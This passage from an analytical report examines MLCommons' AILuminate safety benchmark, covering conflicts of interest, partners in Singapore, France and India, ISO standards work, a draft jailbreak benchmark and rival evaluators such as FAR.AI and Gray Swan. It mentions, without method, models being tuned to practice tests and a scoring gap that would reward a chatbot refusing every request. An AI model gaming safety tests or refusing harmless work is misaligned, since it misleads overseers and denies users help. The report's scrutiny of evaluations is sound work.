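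The argument from directors' duties is sound but limited. A director from Google who skewed the test to favour Gemini would probably be in breach. However, the volunteers who lead workstreams and debate definitions are not directors. Directors also owe their duty to an industry's business league, so they might not breach it by making the test too lenient on every developer.

The open process protects better against favouritism towards one developer than against leniency towards all of them. Of the paper's 22 main authors, only three worked for a developer with a system in the launch results, two at Meta and one at Google DeepMind, while five worked for MLCommons. (Mattson, of Google, signed as a chair.) The group made design decisions by consensus, so rivals could block a rule that helped one of them, but they had little reason to block a rule that suited them all. For example, a chatbot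 that gives medical or legal advice passes if it adds a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is correct. This rule is easy to apply consistently and easy for developers to satisfy. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that there was no public comment period, which might have brought in people with a different view.

MLCommons is right that vendors would suffer if the public stopped believing in safety grades. But a vendor benefits from a good grade while its model is on sale, often for less than a year, and the damage from a discredited benchmark would come later and affect everyone. MLCommons evidently takes the temptation to cheat seriously, since it hides the prompts and threatens to ban offenders permanently. The promised fairness analysis would be more persuasive than the argument about incentives, especially if it included the evaluator's error rates for each developer's models, which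 MLCommons could publish without revealing any hidden prompts.

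## Seeking the status of a standard, 2025 and 2026

MLCommons can publish grades on its own authority, but it cannot make buyers or regulators rely on them. In May 2024 it began looking for partners abroad, and it later sought a place in formal standards and regulated industries. It has found plenty of partners but has found it much harder to get anyone to require an AILuminate grade.

### Partners in Singapore, France and India

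In May 2024, while version 1.0 of its benchmark was in development, MLCommons signed a memorandum of intent with the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore, a non-profit that develops open-source tools for testing AI. A government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), wholly owns the foundation, making the foundation the closest thing the benchmark has to a government backer. AI Verify agreed to develop compatible testing tools that would inform version 1.0.

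Ghosh and colleagues credit the foundation with helping to develop AILuminate and leading the effort to add Chinese and increase the benchmark's use in Asia. The foundation does not seem to have had final authority over any decision, since the working group settled the design by consensus and MLCommons' contractors made most of the business and infrastructure decisions.

The partnership, working with the National University of Singapore, had produced trial scores for Chinese-language models by May 2025. A year later the Chinese test was still at version 0.5. IMDA also works with other test builders. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) announced a test that the agency had developed with Scale AI. The test covers legal reasoning under Singapore law, so it doesn't compete with AILuminate, but it shows that IMDA has not committed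 to one supplier of benchmarks.

MLCommons released the French version of AILuminate at the Paris AI Action Summit on 11 February 2025. It called the release a step towards a global standard, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). MLCommons again named AI Verify as its partner and mentioned no French public body in the announcement. PRISM Eval, a Paris company that probes models for harmful behaviour, supported the work with its testing technology. Its founder, Nicolas Miailhe, praised MLCommons for pushing the industry towards a global standard. He and three PRISM colleagues had co-written the paper on version 1.0, so his praise was not independent.

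The same paper lists a contributor from the European Commission's AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act. At least one official therefore knew the work well, but one person's co-authorship does not commit the Commission to anything.

In May 2025 MLCommons announced a partnership with Nasscom, the trade association of India's technology industry, to develop Hindi tests specific to India. Nasscom could offer local knowledge and access to Indian companies, but it is another industry association and has no regulatory power. When MLCommons launched version 1.0, it promised Chinese and Hindi versions for early 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). In June 2026 it still described Hindi as in development.

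Nasscom has since started building its own test, a national framework that begins with a Hindi pilot, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Nasscom Plans Benchmark for AI Models in Indian Languages*. The two projects could end up sharing material. If they don't, Indian developers may get a local Hindi benchmark before AILuminate's.

Much of the newer work on Asian languages has different leaders. MLCommons names one Microsoft employee and two Google DeepMind employees as leading a project to test models with text and images in languages including Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. It lists IMDA, South Korea's AI Safety Institute and universities in India, South Korea and Japan as collaborators, but not Nasscom.

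This project could give its leaders a lot of discretion. Version 1.0 applied the same safety rules in every language. The new team is adapting the hazard categories to each region because views of harmful content vary. Native speakers check the prompts, which should catch many cultural mistakes. But MLCommons has not described a procedure for resolving disagreements between a government partner and a vendor's researcher about what a country considers harmful.

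### Attacks, agents and banks

In 2025 MLCommons published a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Its policy for unfinished benchmarks is to test mainly open-weight models, which anyone can download, and to leave their names out of the report. Anonymity was reasonable because MLCommons itself considered the draft's automated judge too error-prone for high-stakes decisions. But buyers learned nothing about any particular product, and the draft put little pressure on the makers of closed models.

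MLCommons planned to publish version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, with a public leaderboard naming the models. In June 2026 it still listed only the version 0.5 draft. Keeping models anonymous during development is easy to defend for a few months, but it substantially benefits vendors if development drags on.

The work on agents began with a summit in May 2025. The co-hosts were AI Verify, the French national testing laboratory LNE, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and an AI governance group at Oxford. MLCommons (2025) asked attendees what evidence they would need before launching an agent that could place orders or issue refunds. In June it named 23 organisations that would help develop an open standard for agent reliability, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, AI Verify, LNE and Nasscom. MLCommons did not specify what each would contribute or how they would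 settle disagreements.

Late that year MLCommons introduced the Agentic Product Maturity Ladder, a sequence of tests for agents doing a particular task. An agent must show first that it can do the task, and then that it stays within its supported tasks, before it becomes eligible for tests of how it protects confidential data and, later, resists attack. MLCommons' reason is that testing all of the thousands of possible tasks thoroughly would be too expensive to be practical. This is sensible for directing research money but riskier as a guide to products, because a company can sell an agent that does its job badly and so might never reach the security test.

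The group's most direct approach to regulators has been in finance. MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026) is a letter of 8 July to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The letter announced a separate Financial Services working group that included several banks. One of that group's co-chairs, Michael Hsu, used to head the US agency that supervises national banks, but as a former official he cannot commit a regulator to anything.

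MLCommons asked the board to set up a workstream on AI assurance, hold a conference and encourage standard tests for agents. It argued that banks were holding back because they could not predict how regulators would react. The letter includes no survey or other data to support this, and banks might well have other reasons for caution.

### Listed and cited, but not required

Several organisations have publicised AILuminate. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists *AILuminate benchmark v1.0* in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The AI Alliance, an industry coalition, covers the benchmark in its guide to AI safety. Its entry, *MLCommons AILuminate*, introduces the benchmark mainly by quoting MLCommons. These entries help people find the benchmark but don't require anyone to use it.

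In late 2025 MLCommons announced that two documents on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, referred to its benchmarks and had reached the publication stage. The documents cite the benchmarks as examples of standardised testing, so a company could follow either one without running AILuminate. The announcement did not specify which benchmarks they cite, and the description could also apply to MLPerf.

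MLCommons is helping to write two more documents, one of which, ISO/IEC 42119-8, concerns what makes a good benchmark and how to assess the quality of generative AI. MLCommons has relevant experience, but it would also benefit from criteria that its own tests can meet. It told members that "standards are made by those in the room". ISO's process provides a check, because experts take part through national standards bodies and MLCommons is only a technical contributor.

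MLCommons describes a division of labour in which ISO sets broad objectives and procedures, and benchmarks turn them into measurements that can change as fast as the technology. This is a reasonable account of what a benchmark could add to ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI but does not specify test scores. But ISO has not given MLCommons that role, and another organisation's benchmark could fill it equally well.

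No regulator appears to require an AILuminate grade. In its letter to the Financial Stability Board, 19 months after the release of version 1.0, MLCommons wrote that assurance efforts were still small in scale and influence, partly because of "uncertain recognition by regulatory authorities". It added that AI providers cited their own evaluations and financial institutions built their own tests. By May 2026 MLCommons had counted 109 benchmarked models, but this count does not show how many buyers used the results.

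MLCommons hopes that a commercial service will increase demand. In February 2026 it announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, backed by Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG (MLCommons 2026). The program would offer developers practice and official tests before they release a model, and summarise the results in a risk label for non-specialists. MLCommons committed to building these but gave neither prices nor a launch date for the label. It still invited buyers to begin referring to "risk labels" when assessing vendors.

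The service could weaken MLCommons' rule against evaluation on demand. Under the new programme, developers would build practice tests into their routine work and use them to tune their models. MLCommons would need to limit repeated testing or change the evaluator often. It already relies on sponsors, and would also have a financial reason to keep its testing customers happy.

A simple label may also lead people to think MLCommons has tested more than it has. In April 2026 MLCommons published a map of the testing that AI systems need before deployment. The map covers five kinds of rules, from data protection to preventing help with weapons, each to be tested in ordinary use and under attack. It marks all ten combinations "Testing needed", but AILuminate's safety and jailbreak tests cover only part of the map.

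### The argument over industry-run tests

Rebecca Weiss, MLCommons' executive director, has argued that companies lack a common, trusted way to compare the risks of different models. A study by the research firm SemiAnalysis provides good evidence of a gap. It covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021, according to a Reuters report summarised in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. The companies may have run private tests, but buyers can't compare those.

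A common test would help if developers took part, but AILuminate cannot compel them to. A model from Tencent, one of the nine companies in the study, was among those listed under "Opt Out" and missing from the French results. The SemiAnalysis figures are a stronger argument for compulsory disclosure than for a voluntary benchmark.

MLCommons' other main argument is that realistic tests are expensive and need knowledge scattered across vendors, their customers and researchers. Ghosh and colleagues similarly argue that a consortium can sustain a benchmark for longer than academics alone. Vendors do know a great deal about how people misuse their products. These points support consulting vendors and perhaps charging them for tests, but not letting them help decide which answers pass.

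In its letter to the Financial Stability Board, MLCommons wrote that evidence is more credible when it is "not produced by the party selling the ...". It presented standards bodies like itself as the solution, arguing that they can separate the method and results from vendors' interests. That argument holds against a single vendor evaluating its own model, but it is less convincing when applied to a consortium whose sponsors include several vendors.

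A lenient industry test could take the place of stricter public rules. This could happen in finance, where, according to the letter, the US Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance on managing the risks of financial models excludes generative and agentic AI. An examiner with no detailed rules to apply might accept a good benchmark grade as sufficient, and the benchmark's developers would then have set the rule in practice. MLCommons says tests would complement supervision. It also urged regulators to learn to evaluate AI themselves, which would make them less dependent on outside benchmarks.

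Such displacement would require regulators to rely on AILuminate, which they do not yet appear to do. MLCommons could reduce the risk by following its own advice to the board that a useful result should apply to a defined setting and system version and should expire. It also warned the board against a single, unbounded claim that a system is "safe". The detailed AILuminate reports partly follow this advice, but an overall grade of "Good", or a simple risk label, conflicts with it.

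### Evaluators outside the consortium

By December 2026 buyers and governments had other sources of AI safety assessments. In July FAR.AI, a research non-profit, launched a ranking of models' safeguards with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). In the same month Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reported that a research centre led by China's industry ministry had started building a benchmark. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes its tests of new models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. On 1 December Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced its own index in *Toward a safer future* (2026).

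| Evaluation | Who runs it | Who pays | Are models named? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Industry consortium | Mainly sponsors and members | Yes in official results, no in the jailbreak draft | Harmful chatbot answers |
| AI Security Leaderboard | Research non-profit | Not established | Yes | Cost of defeating safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse |
| Chinese benchmark | Ministry-led research centre | Not established | Not established | Planned tests of content, values, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness |
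| Frontier Hazard Tracker | AI security company | Not established | Yes | Misuse, safeguards and agents' behaviour |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Model-comparison company | Not established | Yes | Refusal of harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless ones |

None of the four appears to use AILuminate. FAR.AI built its own attack toolkit, Gray Swan's researchers write their own benchmarks, and the Chinese centre is designing a new method. Artificial Analysis combines four public tests with one of its own, so it could have included AILuminate's published material but chose other tests.

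FAR.AI's first results show the value of an evaluator outside the consortium. FAR.AI tested four models and found the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro much easier to defeat than those of the other two. It named both companies, although an xAI model was missing from AILuminate's French results and Google helped to fund AILuminate. But FAR.AI's launch post does not identify any funders, so readers cannot tell from it whether any developer has a financial relationship with the organisation.

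FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard that governments could use in procurement. It lists attacks that a model should withstand, based on the defences other developers already use. Like AILuminate's grades, the standard therefore depends on the industry's current performance. FAR.AI warns that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure.

Gray Swan tests new releases quickly. Its report on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is dated 17 November 2026, the month OpenAI released the model. Gray Swan promises to publish every result but, like MLCommons, keeps its test questions private, so outsiders have to trust both organizations' choice of questions. However, the MLCommons working group holds weekly meetings that anyone can join.

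The Artificial Analysis index corrects a weakness in AILuminate's scoring. AILuminate counts only violating answers, so a chatbot that refused every request would get an excellent grade. Artificial Analysis also gives credit for answering harmless requests. But its ties to industry raise some of the same questions about influence. It developed the accompanying list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, both funders of AILuminate 1.0, and its industry partners identified the harms that concerned them most. Its supporters include other model developers and Gray Swan. The first version leaves out bias and manipulation, on the grounds that the right answer there is a matter of judgement.

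Companies are also helping to build the Chinese benchmark, at the research centre's invitation. The centre can presumably overrule them, because it answers to a ministry rather than to members. It also intends the benchmark to support compliance from the start, while MLCommons is still trying to persuade regulators to give its tests that role.
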